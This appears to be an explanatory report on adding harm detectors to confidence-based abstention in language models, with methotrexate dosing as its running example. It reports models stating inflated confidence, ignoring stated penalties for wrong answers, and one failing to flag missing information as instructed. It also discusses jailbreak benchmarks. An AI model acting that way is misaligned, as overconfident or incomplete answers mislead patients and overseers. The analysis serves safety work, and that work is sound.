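# Adding external harm detectors to uncertainty-based abstention in high-stakes uses of language models

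## What a confidence check and a harm detector each do

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large amount of existing text. People ask these models about their medicines, contracts and savings. The answers tend to sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so a reader without the relevant expertise often cannot tell from the wording which ones to trust.

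One response to this problem is abstention: the system withholds an answer, says that it does not know, or passes the case to a person. Developers usually build abstention on a confidence check, which makes the system abstain when a measure of its certainty falls below a threshold. A harm detector is a separate classifier, model or set of rules that judges whether a request or an answer could cause harm, regardless of the main model's confidence. It is one kind of guardrail, a safeguard placed around a model at the time of use. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Most of the evidence on both safeguards comes from medicine, with less from finance, law and other sectors.

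### One request, followed through a system

Doctors prescribe methotrexate for some cancers and for autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Patients with an autoimmune disease take it once a week. Taking it daily by mistake can destroy blood cells and ulcerate the gut, and some patients have died, the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) warned in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020). The regulator knew of 11 British reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020. The case report *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers that found 173 errors with the drug and nine deaths.

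Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a hospital's chat service how often to take methotrexate. A harm detector can act on this request, but the request is innocent, so there is no reason for a detector that receives only the request to stop it.

The model then drafts an answer with instructions to take a tablet every day. The confidence check computes a score for the draft, say 0.97, compares it with a threshold, say 0.80, and lets the draft through. If the score had been 0.60, the system would have withheld the answer and perhaps sent the patient to a pharmacist. A harm detector placed on the answer receives the question and the draft together. The danger first becomes visible here, because the draft recommends daily methotrexate and the patient has no cancer on record. If the detector works, it blocks the draft regardless of the confidence score.

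Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, describe a test case in which a real model makes this mistake. A primary care physician consults Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's outside records give a dose of 10 mg but no schedule, and her pill bottle says daily. The model recommended refilling the prescription at 10 mg daily, with follow-up blood tests in six weeks. Its standing instructions required it to name any missing information on which a recommendation depended, but it named none. Mui and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and report no confidence score, so it is unknown whether a confidence check would have flagged the recommendation. Their proposed corrective actions don't use confidence. They start with a fixed check on dosing frequency and add a pharmacist's review for high-risk refills.

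### Three grounds for abstaining

Researchers have studied several different reasons for withholding an answer, often separately. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, sorts them into three categories. The first concerns the query, which may be ambiguous, incomplete (the survey's example is "What causes the symptoms?" with no patient described) or beyond what anyone could know. The second concerns the model, which may lack the knowledge to answer. The third, which the survey calls human values, covers requests and answers that could compromise safety, privacy or fairness, as well as requests for the model's own opinions.

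Wen and colleagues score each ground for abstaining between 0 and 1. For a request x and an answer y, a(x) is how answerable the request is, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the answer, and h is the fit with human values, scored either for the request alone, h(x), or for the request and answer together, h(x, y). In their scheme, the system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers in full if all of them are 1. Otherwise, it uses a function M chosen by the designer, such as a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of thresholds.

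The survey leaves the choice of M to the designer, and that choice can determine whether a draft that scores poorly for harm is blocked. In the methotrexate case, the request is answerable, so a(x) is 1. Suppose c(x, y) is 0.97 and a harm detector gives the draft a very poor h(x, y) of 0.1. The plain average of the three scores is 0.69, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but a rule that blocks any answer with even one low score would stop it.

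### How a system measures its own confidence

The oldest measure uses token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software can average these over a whole answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the result depends on the answer's length and mixes doubt about wording with doubt about meaning. The model splits the probability among "once a week", "weekly" and "every seven days", so it can look unsure about the dose when only the phrasing varies.

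Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids part of this problem. The system asks the model the same question ten times, with a little randomness, and counts how many answers match. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, but with free text a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group two together if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability (or, in a simpler version, its share of the samples). Entropy is low when one meaning dominates and high when the answers are spread across several meanings. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean "weekly"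 give an entropy of 0, as do ten that all mean "daily". Nine for "weekly" and one for "daily" give about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. The perspective article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows. It could be one for confabulations, but a hospital that relied on it alone would have no safeguard against misconceptions the model had learned.

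The easiest measure to obtain is stated confidence, a number the model gives along with its answer. Wen and colleagues report that these numbers tend to be too high. Developers can train a model to state more accurate ones by penalising the squared gap between the number and the result, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Prompting alone does not reliably correct the overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

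### Kinds of harm detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model adapted for this task. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has it assess only the last turn of a conversation, whether the user's or the system's, and return "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated, such as violent crimes, privacy or "specialized advice". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the first token serves as an "unsafe" score, and operators can set a threshold for it. This kind of harm detector therefore has its own confidence, which can also be misplaced.

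Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, object that a widely used safety benchmark puts legal, medical and financial queries into a single class called "specialized advice". For the methotrexate patient, "weekly" and "daily" are both medical advice, so a detector that sorts by topic will stop both answers or neither.

A developer can instead use a general-purpose model as a judge, giving it the question and the draft and instructing it to look for danger. Nobody has to list the hazards in advance, and the judge can in principle tell a right dose from a wrong one, but only if it has the relevant knowledge. Wen and colleagues also warn that having a model tag its own answers as harmful or harmless may lead it to abstain too often.

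Fixed rules checked against a database involve no probability. *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, contains one that fits the example. The guidance recommends that electronic ordering systems set oral methotrexate to weekly by default and block any daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis, since daily methotrexate is correct in some cancer treatments. The institute wrote the rule for orders typed by people, but it would work equally well on a model's draft if software can extract the drug, frequency and diagnosis from running text. The rule covers only one drug, so someone has to write a rule for every other hazard, and hazards that nobody thought of get through.

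### The confident and harmful answer

Confidence and harm vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Acting on the answer would hurt nobody | Acting on the answer could injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | Ten samples agree that methotrexate comes as a tablet | Ten samples agree that a patient with arthritis should take methotrexate daily |
| **Unsure** | The samples give several different years for the drug's first sale | The samples split between weekly and daily |

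A confidence check handles the split between weekly and daily well by withholding the answer. It also withholds the date of first sale, which does little harm. It correctly passes the tablet answer, but it also passes the daily dose. A stricter threshold cannot fix that, because the daily dose already has the highest possible score, ten out of ten, and a threshold that blocked it would block every answer. This is a reason to add a second layer that does not depend on confidence.

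Unanimous mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those. Larger models show a similar pattern in their stated confidence. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, gave a probability of 0.9 or more to 180 of its 237 wrong answers on another medical exam set. Both studies counted wrong exam answers, many of which might have hurt no one.

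### Misuse and error

"Harm" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In misuse, the user wants to do damage and the model's answer would help, as with instructions for making a poison. In error, the user wants ordinary help and the answer is wrong, as with an incorrect dose of methotrexate. Greater accuracy reduces harm from error but can increase harm from misuse, since a correct poison recipe is more dangerous than a botched one.

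Developers created guardrails largely to address misuse. Dong and colleagues describe them as a way to identify potential misuse in queries and prevent answers that the model should not give. They include hallucination (made-up content) among the problems a guardrail may address, but leave out accuracy because it is arguably the model's responsibility. The benchmarks that Wen and colleagues group under human values likewise focus mostly on toxic language, hate speech and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, though at least one also covers misinformation.

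Seo and colleagues distinguish defending a clinical chatbot against attacks from protecting its users against harmful or misleading answers. Their example is metformin, a diabetes drug. A drug database can answer "What is metformin?", but answering "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?" also requires facts about the patient. Neither question shows bad intent, so a detector that looks for bad intent will miss the risk in the second. A high score at blocking criminal requests is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a wrong dose.

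A confident harmful error is a wrong answer that could harm someone and that passes the confidence check. Its severity is how much damage it would do if someone acted on it. Errors about methotrexate rank high in severity. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* treats the drug as a high-alert medication, one that carries a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. A use of a language model is high-stakes when people are likely to act on its answers and a wrong one could cause serious damage that is hard to undo. The damage need not be physical. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives the example of a portfolio manager who buys a security for a pension fund based on a model's research. The manager signs for the purchase and is answerable for it, while the model faces no consequences.

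### Measuring the two checks

Without safeguards, a system might answer 88 of 100 questions from patients correctly and 12 incorrectly. If a confidence check withholds 20 of those answers, the remaining 80 might include 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Coverage, the share of requests the system answers, is then 80%, and accuracy among the answers given rises from 88% to 95%.

The check has stopped eight wrong answers and twelve right ones. If those twelve were also harmless, each is a false refusal, and the false refusal rate is about 14% (12 of the 88 questions the system could have answered correctly). Suppose that three of the four remaining errors are trivial and the fourth is the daily methotrexate. Coverage and accuracy would be the same if all four were trivial.

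Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 45 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6-sol, an earlier OpenAI model, stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 on questions about financial documents and was right about 82% of the time, although the exact share depends on how one grades the answers. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. If a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

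AUROC measures how well a score separates bad answers from good ones by rank, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect order. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.90 and 0.40. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The same calculation works for a harm detector, with harmful and harmless answers in place of wrong and right ones. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. A model that assigns 0.70 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

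None of these figures describes how two safeguards behave together. Suppose that 100 dangerous drafts reach a system whose confidence check misses 20 of them and whose harm detector also misses 20. About 4 drafts get past both if the mistakes are independent, but 20 do if both safeguards miss the same drafts. Safeguards have shared failures when they miss the same drafts more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. One obvious cause is a judge model that learned the same misconception as the model it checks, whereas a fixed rule about methotrexate has no learned misconceptions.

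## What decision theory says about combining the two checks

Withholding an answer has drawbacks too. A patient who gets no reply about methotrexate has to phone a pharmacist, wait for an appointment or guess. Designers can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of a wrong answer. They can then work out which requests a system should answer and how much a second check is worth.

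### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of A, where A is between 0 and 1. If the system is right with probability c, the average loss is 1 − c for answering and A for abstaining. The system should therefore answer when 1 − c is less than A, that is, when c is greater than 1 − A.

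If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, it should answer at any probability above that threshold, whether 0.88 or 0.96.

Developers often build the same rule into the scores they use to train language models. *TIAR* (2026) points out that scoring a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0 fixes the threshold at 0.5. A model trained this way scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining, even when it is only 51% sure of a dose. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the designer chooses the threshold τ. A right answer gains 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so at τ = 0.85 a right answer gains 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper adds that such a rule gives the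 model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

### When some errors are worse than others

In these schemes every error costs the same. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the general form. The designer attaches a loss to each possible mistake, and the system abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If any wrong answer to a request would have severity S, the expected loss is (1 − c) × S, and the system should answer only if

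(1 − c) × S < A, or equivalently c > 1 − A/S.

With A = 1, the threshold is 0.80 when the severity S is 5 and 0.99 when S is 100. When S is smaller than A, the threshold is negative and the system should always answer. This is probably the case for a question about the year a drug first went on sale.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of two answers, one about taking a tablet with food (severity 5) and one about how often to take it (severity 100). The expected harm is 0.5 for the food answer and 10 for the dosing answer. With A = 1, the system should give the food answer and withhold the dosing answer. Any fixed confidence threshold would either give both answers (at 0.80, for example) or withhold both (at 0.99), because the model is equally sure of them. A single threshold is right for every request only if A/S is always the same, which in practice means that every error is equally bad.

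The loss from abstaining can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets it depend on the case, so the threshold for abstaining varies even when all errors are equally bad. For example, sending a patient to a pharmacist incurs a small loss on a weekday morning and a larger one at night, when the pharmacy is closed.

Franc and colleagues show that organisations that can't assign a loss to abstention have two alternatives. A designer can cap the average loss among the answers given and then answer as many requests as possible, or fix the share of requests to answer and then minimise the loss. As when abstention has an assigned loss, the solution to both problems is to rank the requests by expected loss and answer those below a cut-off. Confidence alone produces the right ranking only when severity is constant, so when severity varies, a system with no information about it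 will rank requests wrongly under any of these goals.

### Where the numbers come from

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a language model supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A given overestimate does more harm as severity increases. In Sánchez's financial test, the model's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. At severity 5, the true expected harm of its answers would be 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, so answering is still slightly better than abstaining, which counts as a harm of 1. At severity 20, the threshold is 0.95, so the model's stated 0.98 still leads it to answer, although the true expected harm is 3.6 and abstaining would still count as only 1.

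Telling a model the stakes and leaving the decision to it has not worked well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025, giving one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above about 0.99, yet the models still answered almost every question. On a set of very hard questions, the researchers then applied the threshold from outside, using each model's stated confidence. All ten models scored better at high penalties, but still below zero, the score for never answering. A rule in the surrounding software is therefore better than an instruction in the prompt, but it can't make up for confidence that is far too high.

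The harm an error does is harder to estimate than its probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that in practice this harm is usually unknown. There is also no common unit for comparing an ulcerated gut with a ten-minute phone call. One way around this is to calculate how bad one outcome must be relative to the other for the decision to change. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) does so for a model that judges other models' answers. Reducing the randomness in its output cut wrong decisions by about 12.8 percentage points and added about 14.7 points of abstentions. By the best estimate, the change is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 0.87 times as bad as a wrong decision. Allowing for the paper's statistical margin, the results support the change only if an abstention is less than 0.165 times as bad.

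### Four ways to combine the checks

The simplest combination blocks an answer if either check rejects it, and it needs only a threshold for each check. Its weakness is that each check measures only one factor of the expected harm, (1 − c) × S. Suppose the system requires a confidence of at least 0.80 and blocks anything with a severity of 50 or more. It would release a draft with confidence 0.90 and severity 40, whose expected harm is 4, but block one with confidence 0.999 and severity 60, whose expected harm is only 0.06. This combination also adds the false refusals of one check to those of the other.

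Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a strict form of veto in law, accepting one model's answer only when a second model chose the same option. The second model checks for correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Each of 5,314 questions shows a passage from a US court opinion and asks which of five holdings (statements of what an earlier court decided) the passage cites. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar wrong one, so the correct response was "none of these". On the questions held back for testing, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Requiring agreement from pplx-decider, a much cheaper model, reduced wrong citations to 9.4% but raised needless reviews by a person from 3.0% to 12.7%.

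The gate therefore required about 1.1 extra reviews for each wrong citation it prevented, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse it is, and tried several values. If the two are equally bad, a cheap model alone does nearly as well as any combination. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, a combination does best for every pair of models tested. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half of the questions to a person.

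A detector can also estimate severity, so that the confidence threshold can be set to 1 − A/S for each request. This approach follows the theory most closely, but it also has the strictest requirements for both checks. The confidence has to be well calibrated, especially near 1, and the detector has to estimate how bad a wrong answer would be rather than label a draft safe or unsafe. A detector that sorts by topic is more useful here than as a veto, because it can identify a question about methotrexate dosing and raise the confidence required to answer it.

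The threshold never exceeds 1, however high the severity, so a system that treats full agreement as a confidence of 1.00 will still give a wrong dose when every sample agrees on it. Replacing raw agreement with measured accuracy fixes this. In the medical exam experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang, full agreement justified a confidence of only 0.87. With A = 1, that is high enough to answer at severities up to about 7.5. Above that, this small model should always abstain, even when every sample agrees.

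A cascade runs the checks in order of how much computation they need. Looking up a rule in a database takes almost none, a small classifier takes a little, and drawing ten extra answers to measure agreement takes about ten times as much as generating the answer itself. If the early checks can only block, a cascade makes the same decisions as a veto with less computation. A cascade becomes dangerous when an early check can also release an answer. If the detector examines only the drafts that the confidence check flags as doubtful, every confident harmful error is released without reaching the detector. Early release is safe only if the early check is very accurate on the answers it releases.

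A cascade can include a step that asks for a missing fact, which may take fewer resources than passing the case to a person. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same partial records of 50 synthetic patients, at four levels of completeness, and let them diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the cases where the record was complete. Compared with a choice only between diagnosing and abstaining, the option to ask prevented some of Qwen's wrong diagnoses but also some right ones.

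The last approach is to learn one score from both signals. Ideally, the detector's result updates the estimate of c. Suppose a draft has a confidence of 0.87, and the detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence to 0.32 after a flag and raises it to about 0.95 after a pass. In practice, a developer can train a model on past examples to predict the loss directly. This is one of two methods that Franc and colleagues propose for any existing classifier. Training needs many graded answers, and severe errors are rare, so the score may mostly reflect common, mild mistakes. The score is also harder to audit than a rule that blocks daily methotrexate.

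### What a second check adds

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 200 would get a harmful wrong answer and 9,800 a good one. The confidence check stops 60% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 10% of the good ones. The detector stops 70% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. The system blocks an answer if either check flags it.

| Checks in use | Harmful answers that get through | Good answers refused |
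|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| Confidence check only | 80 | 980 |
| Detector only | 60 | 490 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 24 | 1,421 |
| Both, if the detector catches 40% of what the confidence check missed | 48 | 1,421 |

If the two checks make mistakes independently, the detector catches 70% of the 80 harmful answers that the confidence check missed, leaving 24. A good answer passes both checks with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the system refuses 14.5% of the 9,800 good answers.

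If the two checks miss harmful answers independently, adding the detector to the confidence check stops 56 more harmful answers and refuses 441 more good ones, or about 8 false refusals per extra harmful answer stopped. If their misses overlap, so that the detector catches only 40% of what the confidence check missed, it stops 32 more and the ratio rises to about 14. When abstentions on the harmful requests are also counted as losses, the detector is worth adding if a harmful answer is at least 9 times as bad as an abstention in the first case, or 15 times as bad in the second.

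The number of false refusals per harmful answer stopped also depends on which check is already in place. A hospital that starts with the detector and adds the confidence check gets 931 more false refusals. If the two checks' mistakes are independent, it stops 36 more harmful answers, or about 26 false refusals for each one. With the overlap, it stops only 12 more, or about 78 for each. Many systems already have a confidence check and consider adding a detector, but with these numbers a designer should also ask whether to keep the confidence check.

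These totals assume that the two checks' false refusals are independent. The total would be lower if the checks tended to refuse the same good answers and higher if they tended to refuse different ones. It could range from 980 to 1,470.

### The mathematics of shared failure

Write m₁ and m₂ for the shares of harmful answers that the two checks miss. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

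where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is zero if they are independent. With m₁ = 0.4 and m₂ = 0.3, independence gives 0.12, or 24 of the 200 harmful answers. The 48 in the overlapping case correspond to a correlation of about 0.53. The separate miss rates alone show only that the number lies between 0 and 60.

Two checks with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same answers, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 100 of the 200 harmful answers are easy and both checks catch them all. Among the 100 hard ones, the confidence check misses 80% and the detector misses 60%, independently of each other. The overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%, but 48 answers get past both checks. Testing on easy examples would greatly overstate the pair's safety.

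Demir's results show a shared failure of this size. The totals imply that pplx-decider alone picks a wrong holding on about 26% of questions. If its mistakes were independent of Gemini's, both would be wrong on about 5% of questions and would choose the same wrong holding even less often. They actually chose the same wrong holding on 9.4%, probably because a missing holding made a question hard for both models.

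A hospital can measure the overlap by running the detector on harmful answers that the confidence check missed. The detector's overall catch rate can't be used instead. A precise estimate requires many cases. If the detector catches 32 of 80 such answers, its true catch rate on answers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods set a threshold without relying on the model's probabilities. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start from a calibration set, a collection of n questions with known answers. The score for each question is the number of extra sampled answers, out of ten, that match the model's main one. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the designer counts W, the number of calibration questions that the system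 would answer wrongly at that threshold, and takes the lowest λ for which

(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 499 questions and α = 5%, W can be at most 24. If a threshold of six matches leaves 31 wrong answers and a threshold of seven leaves 22, the designer chooses seven. The added 1 treats the next, unseen request as if it were an error.

The method guarantees that the probability of answering the next request wrongly is at most α. This holds for any model and any score, provided that the new request and the calibration questions are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source in no particular order). A poor score makes the method abstain more often but does not break the guarantee. In a test with Google's Gemini Pro and α = 10%, a version of the method with 3,200 calibration questions abstained on about 12% of requests and answered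 about 8% wrongly. With 15 calibration questions, it abstained on about half.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, so a system that answers half of them at α = 5% could be wrong in 10% of the answers it gives. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore tested stricter variants that hold with 95% probability for the set actually drawn. Unanimous wrong answers count towards W like any others, so the guarantee still holds when they occur, but if more than a fraction α of the calibration questions get one, the system can meet the limit only by answering nothing.

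A limit on errors among the answers given would be more useful to a patient, but it is harder to prove. Raising the threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones, so this error rate can rise or fall, and the original proof fails. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a corrected guarantee with an extra allowance that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. The allowance tends to be small when confidence ranks errors well. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also offers a guarantee on correctness among the answers given. Its method beat the alternatives on six datasets, but on average only 75.0% of its answers were correct.

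*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction, the older form of the technique, to multiple-choice medical exam questions. Conformal prediction returns a set of options that contains the right one with at least 90% probability, and a large set indicates doubt. A system could abstain whenever the set has more than one option, although a single option may still be wrong.

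### Limiting harm instead of errors

Conformal abstention builds on a more general method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works for any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A loss weighted by harm qualifies: it is S when the system gives a wrong answer of severity S, and 0 when the answer is right or the system abstains. If H is the total harm on the calibration set at a given threshold, the designer takes the lowest threshold for which

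(H + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and α now limits the average harm per request.

Because of the term B, ruling out rare, severe harms takes many calibration examples. If every error counts as 1 and α is 0.05, a system can be allowed to answer some questions after as few as 19 calibration examples, provided it makes no mistakes on them. If the worst error has a severity of 100, with the same α, the minimum rises to 1,999 examples, and one such error on the calibration set raises it to 3,999. When no threshold meets the limit, the procedure selects the strictest setting, which here means abstaining on everything.

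The system can use the harm detector in two ways. It can rank drafts by estimated expected harm, (1 − c) × S, and use the procedure to choose the cut-off. Bad estimates then lower coverage but don't break the guarantee. Alternatively, it can keep separate thresholds for confidence and for the detector. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method to several thresholds set together on one calibration set. Its example doesn't involve a harm detector, but the same approach could set both thresholds of a veto and so account for cases in the calibration data where both checks fail.

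### Where an average guarantee fails

Suppose a hospital limits harmful answers to 1% of requests. Of every 10,000 requests, 9,500 come from general patients, who get a harmful answer 0.4% of the time, and 500 come from dialysis patients, who get one 6% of the time. That makes 38 + 30 = 68 harmful answers, or 0.68%. The hospital meets its limit even though dialysis patients get harmful answers at six times the permitted rate.

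The remedy is to set a separate limit for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several risks at once by finding the threshold each one needs and using the strictest. Each group then needs its own calibration examples, at least 99 for a 1% limit, even if the system makes no harmful errors on them. The strictest threshold will also cause more false refusals for the other groups, and the hospital has to know in advance which groups to separate.

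If a new clinic raised the same hospital's share of dialysis patients from 5% to 30%, harmful answers would rise to about 2.1% of requests and break the overall limit, although neither the model nor the thresholds had changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that have become more common, provided that only the mix of requests has changed and the hospital can estimate by how much. For arbitrary changes, they prove a looser limit, which sums the difference between the old and new requests over every calibration example and multiplies the total by B. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 0.001 for each is enough to make that limit meaningless.

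Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this with incomplete feedback, even if an adversary chooses that feedback, and its guarantee tightens over more rounds. The method still needs someone to report whether answers were right, but in medicine the effects of a wrong dose may not show for weeks.

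## Benchmark tests of confidence as a warning of harm

A confidence check can stop harmful answers only if the model assigns them lower confidence than good ones. Benchmark results on whether models do this range from nearly perfect to poor, depending on the kind of harm and how the model was trained.

### An early success with Llama 2

The most encouraging result comes from Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested it in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) on AttaQ and AutoDAN, two collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They measured certainty by negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log p over all the tokens in an answer, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A high total means the model assigned the answer a low probability, and the system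 withholds the answers with the highest totals.

Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 2 already answered safely 92.1% of the time on AttaQ and 92.5% on AutoDAN. Withholding the least certain 10% of answers raised the safe share of the rest to 95.1% and 99.4%, respectively. Per 1,000 prompts, this stopped about 35 of 79 unsafe answers on AttaQ and withheld about 65 safe ones. On AutoDAN, it stopped about 70 of 75 unsafe answers and withheld about 30 safe ones. A stricter threshold on AttaQ would stop 70% of the unsafe answers but withhold 30% of the safe ones, or about five safe answers for each unsafe one.

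Tomani and colleagues ran the same test on two other models of the same size: the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained further on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Meta had also trained its version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the training.

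| Model | Safe answers, AttaQ | Safe answers, AutoDAN | AUROC, AttaQ | AUROC, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 9.0% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna | 54.1% | 11.5% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 with human feedback | 92.1% | 92.5% | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Confidence worked well as a warning of harm only in the model where a warning was least needed. In Vicuna it had some value on AutoDAN and none on AttaQ. It was close to useless in the base model, whose AUROCs were near chance.

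### Where the signal comes from

Tomani and colleagues conclude that training with human feedback makes a model more aware of its uncertainty about safety. A simpler interpretation, which their experiment doesn't test, is that the score measures how far an answer is from a refusal. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, usually in stock phrases whose tokens are very probable. When an attack succeeds, the model gives a different answer, whose tokens are less probable. The base model hasn't learned these refusals, which would explain why its confidence gave almost no indication of harm.

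The researchers' labelling method fits this interpretation. For their main results, they labelled answers by searching for typical refusal phrases, a method from earlier research on attacks. The test therefore comes close to measuring whether confidence distinguishes refusals from other answers. The labels seem sound on AutoDAN, where a majority vote of three human judges identified exactly the same unsafe answers.

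Llama Guard, Meta's harm detector, did much worse on AutoDAN, rating every answer safe, including the 7.5% that the judges found unsafe. The confidence check caught nearly all of these unsafe answers, so either check can catch harm that the other misses. The results also depend heavily on the choice of labels. Relabelling the AttaQ answers with Llama Guard lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.52 but raised that of a simple count of hedging words such as "perhaps" from 0.51 to 0.92.

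All of these attacks are attempts at misuse. A patient who asks how often to take methotrexate gives the model no reason to refuse, and a model that has learned the wrong schedule can state it without departing from any trained response. Safety training may make confidence a more useful warning of harm on malicious prompts, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a wrong dose.

In the same study, confidence measures had mixed results on ordinary mistakes. On trivia questions, withholding the least certain quarter of answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%. On school mathematics problems, every measure was close to chance. For questions that have no answer, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, counting hedging words worked best. It caught about half of them while wrongly refusing 10% of the answerable questions. The same count was barely better than chance at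 finding wrong answers, so a developer has to know which kind of failure to expect before choosing a measure.

### High-risk errors in radiology

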